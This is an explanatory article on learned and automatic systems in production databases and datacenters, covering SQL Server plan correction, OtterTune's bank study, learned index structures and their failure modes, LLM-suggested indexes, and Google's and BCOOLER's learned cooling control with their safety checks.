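SQL Server can also reverse its optimizer's change to a query plan. A query that has run well may slow down when new statistics lead the optimizer to choose a different plan. Automatic plan correction, which Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* dates to SQL Server 2017, returns the query to its last known good plan.

SQL Server records the processor time of each plan a query has used. It estimates the gain from returning to an earlier plan by multiplying the difference in the two plans' average processor time by their combined number of recorded runs. If the result is more than 10 seconds, it forces the optimizer to use the old plan. Suppose the old plan averaged 0.2 seconds over 15 runs and the new one averages 1 second over 10. The estimated gain is 0.8 × 25, or 20 seconds, so SQL Server forces the old plan. It then keeps measuring, and stops forcing the old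 plan if it is no better than the new one.

Plan correction compares recorded averages with a fixed threshold and doesn't fit a model to data, although Microsoft wrote in November 2017 that the system "automatically learns" when a tuning action makes performance worse. Plan correction is an automatic fallback for a hand-written optimizer, and the same mechanism could protect a database with a learned optimizer.

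Plan correction can't help a query that has never had a good plan, and an old plan may no longer suit a table that has grown. The title of Brent Ozar's video *I Must Be an Idiot: Automatic Tuning Never Works for Me* (2024) suggests that plan correction can also be hard to trigger. A reader who looked into it thought SQL Server might act only when it calculates that a query has regressed, but found the documentation unclear on this point.

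### Tuning settings at a bank

Databases also have hundreds of configuration settings, often called knobs, such as how much memory to use for caching. The optimizer's cost estimates don't cover most of them, so a tuning tool has to try different values and measure the results.

In 2020, Van Aken, Yang and colleagues tested the tuning tool OtterTune at the French bank Société Générale (*An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services*, 2021). They copied the 1.1-terabyte Oracle database of an internal system for tracking IT problems onto five virtual machines. They recorded two hours of real queries and replayed a ten-minute segment containing 230,000 of them. In each round, OtterTune applied a set of configuration values, restarted the database, ran the replay and measured the total time the database spent on requests. A model then chose the next values. A session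 of 150 rounds took three to five days.

OtterTune, the company that later sold the tool, describes this as a study in "a production environment". The machines were in the bank's own datacenter, but all measurements came from replays on copies, so the study belongs to the simulation stage.

The team compared several ways of choosing values. Gaussian process regression predicts the result of an untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is. A neural network can make similar predictions. DDPG is a reinforcement learning method, and DDPG++ is the team's simplified version, which learns faster. The baseline was a form of random sampling that spreads its trials evenly over the possible values. The table shows how far the best configuration from each method reduced database time compared with the bank's own settings:

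| Method | 10 settings, chosen by administrator | 40 settings, chosen by administrator | 10 settings, chosen by OtterTune | 20 settings, chosen by OtterTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | over 35% | 40% | 26% | 27% |
| Neural network | 45% | 40% | about 40% | 15% |
| DDPG | over 35% | 18% | 19% | none |
| DDPG++ | 43% | 32% | 17% | under 10% |
| Random sampling | over 35% | 10% | about 40% | under 10% |

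The 45% gain is impressive because the bank's administrators had already partly tuned this database. But random sampling did nearly as well with ten settings to adjust, and fell far behind only with 40. Three settings mattered most. The best configurations raised the main cache from 4 gigabytes to between 20 and 30, raised the cache for large objects from 10 gigabytes to 15, and turned on a newer version of the optimizer's features. An administrator might have captured much of the gain by making those changes by hand, though the team didn't test this at the bank. It did run a similar test on a standard benchmark with two open-source databases, where adjusting just two settings as the manuals advise gave 75–95% of the learned tuners' performance.

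### Noise and failed trials

With the same settings and queries, a single virtual machine's results varied by as much as a factor of four over six months. Van Aken and colleagues attribute this to the disks it shared with the bank's other systems. A 45% cut in database time is a factor of only 1.8, so comparing one measurement before tuning with another a month later would not have reliably shown whether tuning helped. To get a fair comparison, the team ran each final configuration three times on each of three machines, alongside the bank's default settings.

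Oracle's own maintenance caused a nightly dip in performance by recalculating the optimizer's statistics every evening. The team switched this task off for the experiments, but a live database needs it.

Oracle failed to start with some of the configurations, and it crashed partway through the replay when its cache was too large. Other configurations stretched the ten-minute replay to several hours, so the team cancelled any run that passed 45 minutes. It cancelled 1.8% of replays for configurations chosen by the Gaussian process and 32.4% for those chosen by random sampling.

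Cancelled runs can also give the model misleading data. The database handles fewer queries in a cancelled run, so its total time is lower and a terrible configuration can look good. The team corrected for this by scaling up the measurements, so a run cancelled halfway through its transactions after using 9,000 seconds of database time counted as 18,000. A configuration that crashed the database received a score twice as bad as the worst seen so far.

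On a live database, many of these trials would have caused an outage or a severe slowdown. Testing on copies avoids this, but it requires paying for the machines, getting approval to copy the data and setting up a realistic replay. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that whether tuning is worthwhile depends on how much the application matters to the business. Reusing a model could cut the number of trials, but the best model trained on the benchmark improved performance by only 23% after 20 rounds on the bank's workload.

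### OtterTune's closure and Microsoft's SelfTune

OtterTune's founders turned their research into a commercial tuning service. In slides for a conference talk, the company listed practical needs that a better model wouldn't meet, such as safe limits for each setting, a schedule for making changes and explanations for customers. It also described the business side as a bigger challenge than the technical side.

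OtterTune closed in June 2024. Andy Pavlo, one of its founders, publicly blamed a failed acquisition offer from a PostgreSQL company backed by private equity, and gave few details. The closure is therefore little evidence of how well the tuning worked. OtterTune's commercial service had run on live databases, but there is no independent measurement of its results to compare with the bank study.

Microsoft's SelfTune, which the company's researchers described in 2023, adjusts settings on live machines instead of copies. It changes a setting slightly, measures the effect and uses reinforcement learning to move the setting in the direction that helps. Microsoft used it on tens of thousands of machines running a scheduler for background tasks, to adjust how many jobs could use each machine's processor and disk at once. The researchers report that throughput rose by as much as 20%. SelfTune reached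 at least a trial on live traffic, but it tuned a task scheduler, not a database. Background jobs can usually tolerate a short slowdown, so they are easier to experiment on than a bank's transactions.

### Can a tuner predict which indexes will do harm?

Azure reverses an index change only after it has slowed something down. To test whether a tool could predict such regressions, Wu and colleagues ran Microsoft's standard index tuner on four benchmarks and ten real workloads. They counted a query as a regression if it took at least 50% longer with the new indexes.

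When the tuner added all its recommended indexes for a query at once, 46 of 724 queries regressed, but total running time fell by 47%. When it added them one at a time, 101 of 988 steps caused a regression, and total running time rose by 36%. That rise came from one customer workload, which went from 8.7 hours to 13.3. The other workloads combined ran about a quarter faster.

Most of the serious regressions, 23 of the 28 that Wu and colleagues classified, came from a nested loop join like the one in the Paris example. When the optimizer underestimates the number of rows, a new index makes the loop look even faster. In one case, the optimizer expected about 53,000 rows and got 4.4 million, and that part of the query slowed from 1.9 seconds to 5.4.

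The tuner had recommended that index partly because its comparison was flawed. SQL Server gathers new statistics when it creates an index, and these can change the optimizer's plan even if no query uses the index. In this case, the new statistics alone led the optimizer to a plan even slower than the one that used the index. The tuner compared the index with that slower plan instead of the plan the customer was already using, so a harmful change looked like an improvement.

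Researchers have tried to catch such cases with supervised learning. Ding and colleagues trained a model on past query runs to compare the costs of two plans for the same query. But Wu and colleagues found that learned detectors often do poorly on databases they weren't trained on, which is a form of distribution shift. More training data might help, but *Hybrid Cost Modeling for Reducing Query Performance Regression in Index Tuning* notes that it is typically expensive to collect.

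Wu and colleagues' own detector uses hand-written rules. It corrects the new plan's estimated cost using the actual row counts from the old plan, which has already run. In the example above, the old plan's run showed that the table returned about 83 times as many rows as the optimizer had estimated. With that correction, the nested loop's estimated cost is no longer low. The detector significantly outperformed the learned ones in their tests, although they didn't give the learned detectors the same row counts. It also targets only the nested-loop pattern, and they don't rule out new patterns on other databases and workloads. The work is still at the simulation stage.

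The index tuner *UTune* (2026) estimates how uncertain its learned models are and uses that estimate when choosing which indexes to try. In experiments with fairly stable workloads, it spent less effort exploring and settled on good indexes faster than earlier tuners.

Large language models can also suggest indexes without using the optimizer's cost estimates. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the text of each query, its current plan and a description of the tables. They asked for recommendations five times and measured how long the query took with each. For 31% of queries, the best of the five made the query at least 20% faster than Microsoft's standard tuner did. But the recommendations varied a lot between attempts, and the worst slowed queries severely, so an operator would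 have to build and test all five to find the best.

The optimizer's estimates couldn't separate the good suggestions from the bad ones. When Wang and colleagues added GPT-5's suggestions to the standard tuner's list for single queries, the tuner often made the same choice as before or a worse one. Newer language models may give better suggestions, but someone would still have to test them. Wang and colleagues also turned the patterns in GPT-5's answers into a simple program with fixed rules, which kept most of the benefit and always gave the same answer for the same input.

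They conclude that language models can't be used safely for this without validation, which takes a lot of resources and can disrupt a live system. They suggest database branching as one option, which creates a separate version of a database for testing without copying all its data. Testing an index before release, as Meta does, would then take fewer resources, though the tests would still need a realistic sample of the customer's writes.

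## Why are learned index structures rare in production?

Azure and Meta's AIM automatically add conventional indexes, whereas a learned index replaces the index structure itself with a model. Few databases have adopted learned indexes since researchers proposed them in 2017. Those that accept new records still have problems with slow rebuilds, lost keys and missing crash recovery. Using them on files that never change avoids most of these problems, but a faster index often saves little there because most of the time goes to reading the disk and running the rest of the query.

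### From a B-tree to a model

A B-tree narrows a search in steps. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 100 million sorted records and 100 keys per page. The keys on the top page divide the records into 100 ranges of a million, and the database picks the range that contains the key it wants. The second page narrows the search to 10,000 records, the third to 100, and the fourth to a single record. Searching a page takes about 50 processor cycles if the page is already in the processor's cache, and 50 to 100 more if it isn't.

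A B-tree is therefore already a model of a kind, since it takes a key and returns a position that is right to within one page. Another model can do the same job if something corrects its errors. The model that Kraska and colleagues proposed estimates F(key), the fraction of keys that are less than or equal to the one wanted, and predicts:

position = F(key) × N

If a table holds a million consecutive keys starting at 1,000,000, a linear function can calculate each record's exact position from its key. For example, key 1,000,009 is at position 10. A B-tree would still have to search its pages to find that record.

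Real keys are less regular, so a short search corrects the model's prediction. After training, the software runs the model on every key and records its worst error in each direction. Suppose its predictions are never more than 40 positions too high or 60 too low. For a predicted position of 5,000,000, the record must lie between 4,999,960 and 5,000,060. A binary search of that range takes at most 7 comparisons, while a search of all 100 million records takes up to 27.

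In the first attempt at a learned index, a small neural network took about 80,000 nanoseconds to predict a position among 200 million log records, compared with about 300 for a B-tree. Much of the network's time was overhead from TensorFlow, which was designed for larger models. The team then turned the models into plain compiled code and arranged them in stages, with a top model choosing which of many smaller models predicts the position. This version was up to 70% faster than a well-tuned B-tree and used about a tenth of the memory.

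Those tests were read-only. Kraska and colleagues left write-heavy workloads as an open problem and did not argue for replacing conventional indexes completely. In *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020) confirmed the advantage over several well-tuned conventional indexes. Their data was also read-only and was held in memory as one dense array, unlike the data in most production databases.

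### Bigtable lets the model place the records

Google's Bigtable stores data on disk across many servers. It holds new records in memory until there are enough to write out as a sorted file, called an SSTable, which never changes. The file is divided into blocks, and an index lists the last key in each block. When the index is too large for memory, a lookup may have to read one or two index blocks from disk before reading the data.

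In *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (2020), Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues replaced Bigtable's index with a linear model. Bigtable requests usually take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so making the search a few hundred nanoseconds faster would make no difference. The benefit had to come from an index small enough to stay in memory.

The original design would have worked badly here because correcting a wrong prediction means reading another whole block from disk. So the team fitted the model first, then used it to assign records to blocks.

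The software starts by turning each key, a string of characters, into a number. If it allowed for every possible character at every position, only the first few characters would fit. It therefore checks which range of characters occurs at each position and gives each position its own base. In the paper's example, the only keys are "aab", "bdd" and "bcb". The first character runs from a to b (2 values), the second from a to d (4 values) and the third from b to d (3 values). The letters of "bcb" count as 1, 2 and 0, so its number is:

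1 × (4 × 3) + 2 × 3 + 0 = 18

By the same rule "aab" becomes 0 and "bdd" becomes 23, so the numbers keep the keys in alphabetical order.

Next, for every record, the software adds up the sizes of all the records before it. It fits a line, f, that predicts this number of bytes from the key's number. The line then assigns each record to a block:

block number = ⌊f(k) / τ⌋

In this formula, k is the key, τ is the intended block size, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 32-kilobyte blocks, a record whose predicted offset is 100 kilobytes goes into block 3 (100/32 is about 3.1), even if 130 kilobytes of data actually come before it. A later lookup repeats the calculation and reads the same block. Errors in the line make the blocks uneven in size, but they can't send a lookup to the wrong block. Because the line never slopes downward, the blocks stay in key order and the database can still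 scan a range of keys. A separate list gives each block's location on disk, and the index doesn't have to store any keys.

Mean latency fell by 36% for lookups of single records and by 22% for scans of 100 rows. 99th-percentile latency fell by 38% for lookups and stayed the same for scans. Writes were no slower, because Bigtable trained each model in the background while it created the file.

The test conditions suited the design. Abu-Libdeh and colleagues used five tablet servers, the machines that serve Bigtable's data, with 4 gigabytes of memory each. The table had 256 million 1-kilobyte rows, more than ten times what the servers' memory could hold, so a smaller index was especially useful. The keys were random integers, which are spread evenly and fit a straight line almost perfectly. With clustered keys, the line could overfill some blocks and leave others nearly empty. The team mentions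 similar early gains with other key distributions but gives no figures. It calls its results preliminary, and the experiment belongs to the simulation stage.

There seems to be no public account of whether Google later used the design for live data. The abstract of Baltieri, Beran and colleagues' *Twenty years of Bigtable* (2026) mentions new features and improvements in general terms, without naming learned indexes. An abstract leaves out most details, so this isn't evidence either way.

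### An exception in a search database

Vashisth and Kemme (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB* that learned indexes are "not yet used in production systems". In *PostLearn*, Fuad, Vashisth and colleagues (2026) say more narrowly that they know of no relational database that offers one.

One exception is Manticore Search, an open-source database for text search and analytics. Its secondary indexes use a learned index called the PGM-index, which estimates where each key is stored using a series of short straight lines. According to the changelog on Manticore Search's *Reporting bugs* page, these indexes arrived as a beta feature in May 2022 and have been on by default since February 2023. The changelog also lists a crash that one of them caused, since fixed, and an instruction to rebuild the indexes after updating values in place. The manual gives no measured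 comparison with a B-tree on users' data.

### Inserts cause bursts of rebuilding

Inserting a record shifts every later record by one position, so predictions get worse as data arrives. ALEX, an updatable learned index that appears in many of these studies, leaves gaps in its arrays so that a new key usually fits close to its predicted position. When an array is 80% full, ALEX copies it into a larger one and refits the model.

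Namuganga and Bindschaedler (*Synchronized Rebuilds*, 2026) tested 13 indexes, nine of them learned, in more than 4,000 runs. They found that ALEX+, the multithreaded version of ALEX, rebuilt its arrays in bursts. An index built from existing data starts with every array 70% full, and an array is rebuilt when it reaches 80%. If new keys are spread evenly, all the arrays reach 80% at about the same time, when the data has grown by a factor of 0.8/0.7, or 8/7. Each rebuild leaves an array 60% full, so the next burst comes after the data grows by a further factor of 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. An index that starts with 100 million keys should therefore have bursts at about 114, 152 and 203 million.

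The measurements matched the formula's predictions. An index grew from 100 million to 400 million real keys on one thread, in 24 batches of inserts. The formula predicted bursts in five of those batches, and 89% of the inserts that took over 100 microseconds fell in them. Lowering the starting level to 60% and the level after a rebuild to 50% moved the bursts to where the formula now predicted them.

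A rebuild also locks its array, and any other thread that reaches the array must restart its operation. With 16 threads, a rebuild held the lock for 0.44 milliseconds on average and 8 milliseconds at worst. A B-tree has similar bursts when its pages fill up together, but each page holds about a thousandth as many entries, so each split is quick.

Percentiles can hide these delays. The 99.9th percentile of 100,000 inserts is roughly the 100th slowest. In a single-threaded test, Namuganga and Bindschaedler started the arrays at varied fill levels, and the worst 99.9th percentile for any batch fell from 181.6 microseconds to 0.77. The number of slow inserts hardly changed, from 594 to 597, but they were spread out so that no batch had enough of them to affect the percentile. With 16 threads, the same change increased the number of slow inserts by 60%.

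The table compares the indexes run with 16 threads. Each index started with 100 million keys and added 300 million more. XIndex, FINEdex, LIPP+ and SALI are other learned indexes, and ART is a conventional one.

| Index | Time for inserts | Peak memory | Inserts over 100 µs | Were all keys there afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEX+ (repaired) | 17.2 s | 18.0 GB | 70,928 | Yes |
| ALEX+ with background rebuilding | 17.3 s | 18.6 GB | 4,029 | Yes |
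| LIPP+ | 102.6 s | 63.4 GB | 59,047 | Yes |
| SALI | 38.0 s | 75.8 GB | 83,879 | Yes |
| XIndex | 45.7 s | 30.3 GB | 4,793 | Stuck in 4 of 9 runs |
| FINEdex | 33.8 s | 40.3 GB | 5,753 | Keys missing in 2 of 9 runs |
| B-tree | 25.5 s | 15.4 GB | 6,943 | Yes |
| ART | 21.8 s | 29.4 GB | 103,187 | Yes |

The B-tree used the least memory and had few slow inserts, which helps to explain why operators keep it. But in a separate workload of 90% lookups and 10% inserts, its median lookup took 918 nanoseconds, compared with 456 for ALEX+.

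The second row of the table shows the researchers' own remedy, which puts new keys into a small temporary buffer while background threads rebuild the array. This removed most of the slow inserts but used four extra threads. When keys arrived in sorted order, however, slow inserts rose from 59,272 to 94,112 and the run took 40% longer. This is a serious limitation because order numbers and timestamps often arrive in sorted order.

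*HIRE* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited adoption of learned indexes to high tail latency, weak range queries and inconsistent results. It proposes an index that combines learned and conventional parts. The paper reports that, in laboratory tests on map data that is hard to model, the index's tail latency was up to 37% lower than a B-tree's and up to 68% lower than ALEX's.

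### Lost keys and crash recovery

Losing keys is a worse fault in an index than being slow, because records disappear from query results. Namuganga and Bindschaedler looked up every inserted key after each run, which the standard benchmark doesn't do. Three of the five learned indexes built for concurrent use lost keys or stopped making progress. In a stress test of eight runs with 32 threads, the released version of ALEX+ crashed in one run, and after three others, 19% to 92% of the sampled keys were missing.

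The failures of XIndex and FINEdex are less certain, because both use an Intel math routine that the researchers had to replace with their own code. The ALEX+ failures came from three programming errors, and after repairs ALEX+ found every key in all 120 runs. These were faults in research software, so they don't show that a learned index must lose data. But an operator who adopted one would have to find and fix such errors, while conventional indexes have had decades of use.

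PostLearn, a prototype that Fuad and colleagues built by adding the learned index ALEX+ to PostgreSQL, can't recover its index after a crash. PostgreSQL, a widely used relational database, keeps its B-tree indexes in fixed-size pages on disk and logs changes so that it can restore them. PostLearn keeps its index in shared memory outside those pages, so the index is lost when the database restarts. Saving the index to a file and reloading it would work only if the data never changed. Supporting updates would require regular snapshots coordinated with the log.

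PostgreSQL runs a separate process for each client, and the locks in ALEX+ work only between threads of a single process. PostLearn therefore supports only reads after it has built the index, and is still at the simulation stage.

### Keys that an attacker chooses

A learned index's search time, unlike a B-tree's, depends on how the keys are distributed. Someone who can add records might therefore be able to slow down everyone's lookups by choosing keys that the index handles poorly.

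Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, tested how hostile keys affect lookups in ALEX, a learned index. Hostile keys added while the index was running made lookups of the original keys up to 2.8 times slower, and random keys often slowed them as much as keys chosen with knowledge of the index's internals. Hostile keys that were already in the data when ALEX built the index slowed lookups by at most 3%. Jue didn't run the first test on a B-tree, so it isn't clear how much a conventional index would have slowed down as it grew.

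The 3% figure may not hold for other designs. Jue cites earlier attacks on the original staged models in which planted keys made prediction errors up to 24 to 70 times larger. The PGM-index avoids this by starting a new line whenever the current one would be wrong by more than a chosen number of positions, ε. According to the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), n keys never need more than n/(2ε) lines. With a million keys and ε = 64, that is at most 7,812. Hostile keys can make such an index larger, up to that limit, but can't push its prediction errors above ε. The survey lists hostile sequences of updates as an open question.

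### The case for static files

Defenders of learned indexes reply that many databases don't need to insert anything into an index on disk. RocksDB, a storage engine that Meta, Uber and Netflix use, works much like Bigtable. New records go into a small table in memory, and the files on disk never change. The software can train each file's index once, as it writes the file. The index doesn't change after that, so readers don't need locks, and it survives a crash because it is stored in the file with the data. Each new file also gets a new model, which limits distribution shift.

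This answers most of the objections well. In Bigtable's version, however, the line determines the block sizes, so badly skewed keys could still produce some very large blocks.

Vashisth and Kemme built a version of RocksDB called MountDB on this principle. Its disk index is a PGM-index that is trained only on the first key of each block and whose predictions are off by at most one block. MountDB reads the predicted block and its two neighbours in a single request, and it uses blocks a third of the usual size to avoid reading more data. About 78% of successful lookups found the record in the predicted block. Unlike Google's design, MountDB doesn't change the layout of the data blocks, which makes it less risky to adopt.

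Learned indexes were harder to use for the table in memory. With 1 gigabyte of memory, ALEX+ handled up to three times as many writes as RocksDB's skip list, a conventional sorted structure. But these tables usually hold only 64 megabytes. At that size, RocksDB replaced the table about every 0.4 seconds, while ALEX+ needed roughly three times that long to adapt to the keys, so it lost its advantage. MountDB gives each new table the structure of an earlier one and refreshes that structure after every ten tables. In a test that switched between six kinds of keys, 100 million inserts took 98 seconds with this method, 146 seconds without it and 161 seconds with the skip list.

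### Why the savings shrink

MountDB, which also belongs to the simulation stage, handled up to 1.77 times as many requests as RocksDB on read-only workloads. The difference almost vanished when Vashisth and Kemme forced every file read to go to disk. The conventional index takes up only about 0.45% of a RocksDB file, and MountDB's learned index takes 0.26%, so the memory savings are small. Bigtable gained more because its conventional index was too big for memory and caused extra disk reads. MountDB's tests used only numeric keys, so the results don't cover databases with text keys.

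The savings shrank even more in PostgreSQL. ALEX+ handled 2.8 times as many lookups as a B-tree when tested on its own, but only 1.46 times as many inside PostgreSQL. When Fuad and colleagues included the time to send results to clients, the advantage fell to 3–10%. A similarly small gain would be expected if searching the index took a tenth of a request's time. Making it 2.8 times faster would cut the total to 0.9 + 0.1/2.8, or about 94% of the original time, which would allow 7% more requests. The B-tree was also faster for scans of more than 1,000 rows, because ALEX+ has to skip the gaps in its arrays.

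Operators have to weigh a gain of that size against simpler improvements. RocksDB's *interpolation search* (2026) describes a feature that needs no trained model. It estimates a key's position in an index block by drawing a straight line between the block's lowest and highest keys. If a block holds every key from 0 to 1,023, interpolation search finds key 900 in one step, while binary search takes about ten.

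Guessing a key's position along a straight line works badly when keys are unevenly spaced, so RocksDB can fall back to binary search. When it writes a block, it divides the standard deviation of the gaps between keys by the mean gap. Gaps of 9, 10, 11 and 10 give about 0.07, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 37 give about 1.56. In the recommended setup, RocksDB uses the straight-line guess only if the result is below 0.2. In RocksDB's own benchmark with fairly even keys, this raised read throughput by 9.2%. The feature is optional for now, but RocksDB's developers plan to turn the automatic choice on by default after a few more releases.

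ScyllaDB, another database that stores its data in SSTables, has sought the same savings with a hand-designed index. Since version 2026.2, it has by default indexed new files with a trie, a tree that stores the shared beginnings of keys only once. The release notes cite lower memory use and faster lookups.

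## What happened when learned systems ran datacenter cooling?

Every operator that has published a live test of learned cooling control reports savings, from about 9% to 40%, and none reports that servers overheated. In each case, the system's builders or operators measured the results themselves. The percentages are hard to compare because some refer to a whole cooling plant and others to fans alone. The 40% saving that Google announced in 2016 was probably less than 2% of the whole building's electricity use. Google wrote in 2018 that its system controlled cooling in "multiple" datacenters, and doesn't seem to have published a number since.

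### How a cooling plant moves heat

Air handling units on the server floor blow hot air from the servers over coils filled with cold water, then return the cooled air to the servers. Pumps carry the warmed water to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second loop of water. That loop runs to cooling towers outdoors, where some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it. On cold days, some plants can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors.

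When the cooling towers run harder, they send colder water to the chillers, which then need less electricity. The best balance between the two depends on the weather, the amount of heat and how many machines are running, and hand-written rules account for these only roughly. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe a plant whose rules kept the tower water setpoint constant. Their learned controller, BCOOLER, usually chose a lower setpoint, and the plant used less power overall.

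Mistakes in a cooling plant are slow to appear because water stores a lot of heat. Suppose a chilled-water loop holds 100 tonnes, and a controller provides 500 kilowatts too little cooling. Warming that much water by one degree Celsius takes about 420 megajoules, so the temperature rises by one degree in 14 minutes. A controller that acts every five minutes could make two more decisions before anyone notices a problem. If the plant then has 250 kilowatts of cooling to spare, it needs 28 minutes to cool the water back down.

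Some decisions are also hard to reverse. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, but the chillers BCOOLER controlled could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, a controller therefore had to predict whether the others could meet the cooling demand for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for that decision and a model that predicted 15 minutes ahead for most other decisions.

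### Google's recommendations and the 40% figure

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that gave recommendations to the people running a Google datacenter. Neural networks learned from past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the whole building's energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the system could check its recommendations against the plant's operating limits.

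Google tested the recommendations at a live datacenter. On the day shown in its graph, PUE dropped when operators turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. Evans and Gao report that the system consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, which reduced "PUE overhead" by 15%. Switching the system on and off is a better test than comparing one year with another, but Evans and Gao don't give the number of test days or any weather data, so readers can't tell how typical that day was.

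The overhead is all the energy the building uses beyond its computing equipment. Suppose the equipment uses 100 units of energy and everything else uses 10, for a PUE of 1.10. Cutting the overhead by 15% saves 1.5 units out of 110, or 1.4% of the total. If those 1.5 units are 40% of the cooling energy, cooling used 3.75 units before the cut, and the other 6.25 units of overhead went to things like electrical losses.

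A PUE of 1.10 is realistic for Google, whose datacenters averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to its page *Driving sustainable innovation for society*. The same page cites an industry survey average of 1.54. At that PUE, a 15% cut in overhead would save about 5% of the building's energy.

Journalists have often misread the 15%. eWeek's *Google Taps AI to Cut Energy Used to Cool Its Data Centers* (2016) reported it as a cut in overall energy use. That would be impossible in the example above, where removing the entire overhead would save only 9%. Data Centre Magazine (2026) called it a 15% improvement in PUE itself. Starting from 1.10, that would give a PUE of 0.94, meaning the building used less energy than the equipment inside it.

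### From recommendations to direct control

Google's operators said they had learned useful things from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision, so Google let the system control the cooling directly.

Gamble and Gao report a 12% reduction in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling when direct control began, and a reduction of about 30% nine months later. A ton is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kilowatts.

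This time, the comparison was with the plants' performance before AI control, which is weaker evidence than an on/off test because repairs, weather and changes in server load can also affect the result. The published graph uses a trailing twelve-month average, which would even out the seasons only after a full year of direct control, and the system had been running for just a few months. The season probably mattered, since one operator praised the system for using winter conditions to make colder water than usual.

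Gamble and Gao attribute the rising savings to more data, and the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million in the same period. That is plausible, but they don't describe comparing the model with a frozen copy, as the Puffer team did with Fugu. The 40% figure for recommendations and the 30% figure for direct control have different baselines, and Google had deliberately limited direct control to a narrower range of settings for safety, so the drop doesn't mean that direct control worked less well.

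It is also unclear whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. Rawat doesn't count it as a confirmed case without a first-hand public source showing that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER reinforcement learning and describe its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's datacenters.

### Eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that keep the system safe:

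1. The system estimates its uncertainty and discards actions it has low confidence in.
2. Two layers of checks verify each action, one in the cloud and one at the datacenter.
3. The cloud system and the plant stay in constant communication.
4. Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety constraints.
5. After a violation, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state.
6. Transfers of control are smooth, so that the plant's settings don't change suddenly.
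7. The site's own rules and heuristics take over when AI control ends.
8. A person can override the system at any time.

The first check happens before an instruction leaves the cloud. Google hasn't published its confidence formula, but BCOOLER's gives an idea of how such a check can work. Ten neural networks with the same design start from different random weights and see the training data in different orders. They tend to disagree most about situations that are rare in the data. BCOOLER accepts an action only if, for every predicted reading with an upper limit:

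average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. If the networks predict an average of 44°F with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the average plus one standard deviation is 44.5°F, and BCOOLER allows the action. With the same average but a standard deviation of 1.5°F, the sum is 45.5°F, and BCOOLER rejects it. BCOOLER similarly gives less weight to uncertain energy savings than to reliable ones.

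A confidence limit fails if all the networks are wrong in the same way, for example because they all use the same faulty sensor. The local control system's check doesn't depend on the networks, because it compares each instruction with its own constraints. But an instruction can satisfy those constraints and still make the plant too warm half an hour later. Monitoring is meant to catch that case, but it reacts only after a reading has crossed a limit, so the limits must leave enough room for the plant to recover after the site's rules take over.

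In principle, the layers compensate well for each other's weaknesses. Gamble and Gao don't report how often each layer rejected an action or ended AI control, so there is no public record of how much the layers contributed in practice.

### Why the old controller's records teach so little

Google also tested a learned controller on the air handling units of one large server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) explain that each unit had its own PID controller, a hand-tuned feedback rule that corrects the gap between a reading and its target. Because these controllers worked independently, some units could do little while others ran at full capacity.

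The team replaced them with a planner like the one in Fugu. A linear model predicted temperatures and air pressures across the floor from the last five readings, taken 30 seconds apart. The planner chose fan speeds and water valve openings for all the units together.

To learn the model, the system changed every fan and valve setting at random for three hours. Setting up cooling control on a new server floor normally takes weeks. The system stayed within ranges known to be safe from past records, and the team limited the size of each change to avoid wearing out the equipment.

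The team also trained a second model on a week of records from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration used to train the first. The second model controlled the floor less efficiently, at an average cost of 117.9 compared with 110.2. The PID controllers had kept the cooled air a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model trained on their records could learn that difference without learning what the fans and valves do.

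BCOOLER's designers had less than a year of records from a rule-based controller that often made the same choices. Their networks learned to predict energy use without using the controller's actions at all. The predictions looked accurate because the actions hardly varied, but they were useless for choosing between actions.

The team found the fault by checking the model's predictions in situations where they knew what the answer should be. For example, running two chillers when the building needs little cooling wastes energy, so the predicted energy use should fall if one is switched off. The engineers turned a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests, and decided whether to release a new model mainly by its average result. They also gave the model fewer sensor readings, and eventually trained it only on data collected while BCOOLER was in control. They had about ten times as much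 data from when the rulebook was in control, but it was less informative.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still lists the low diversity of such records as an obstacle to learning from them. Exploring on live equipment solves this problem but carries some risk. BCOOLER kept the risk small by exploring only 5% of the time and only with actions that had passed its checks.

### Comparing controllers when the weather changes

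Controllers are harder to compare in a cooling plant than in a video service, which can randomly assign thousands of sessions to two controllers on the same evening. A plant can run only one controller at a time, so the weather may differ between tests, and cool weather can easily reduce energy use more than better control does.

Lazic and colleagues ran their controller for one day and compared it with a week of PID control. To make the comparison fairer, they grouped the readings by server load and incoming water temperature, and used only those where both controllers were close to their targets. The costs in the table combine fan power and water use in the planner's own units.

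| Incoming water | Server load, share of maximum | Cost, PID controllers | Cost, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 |

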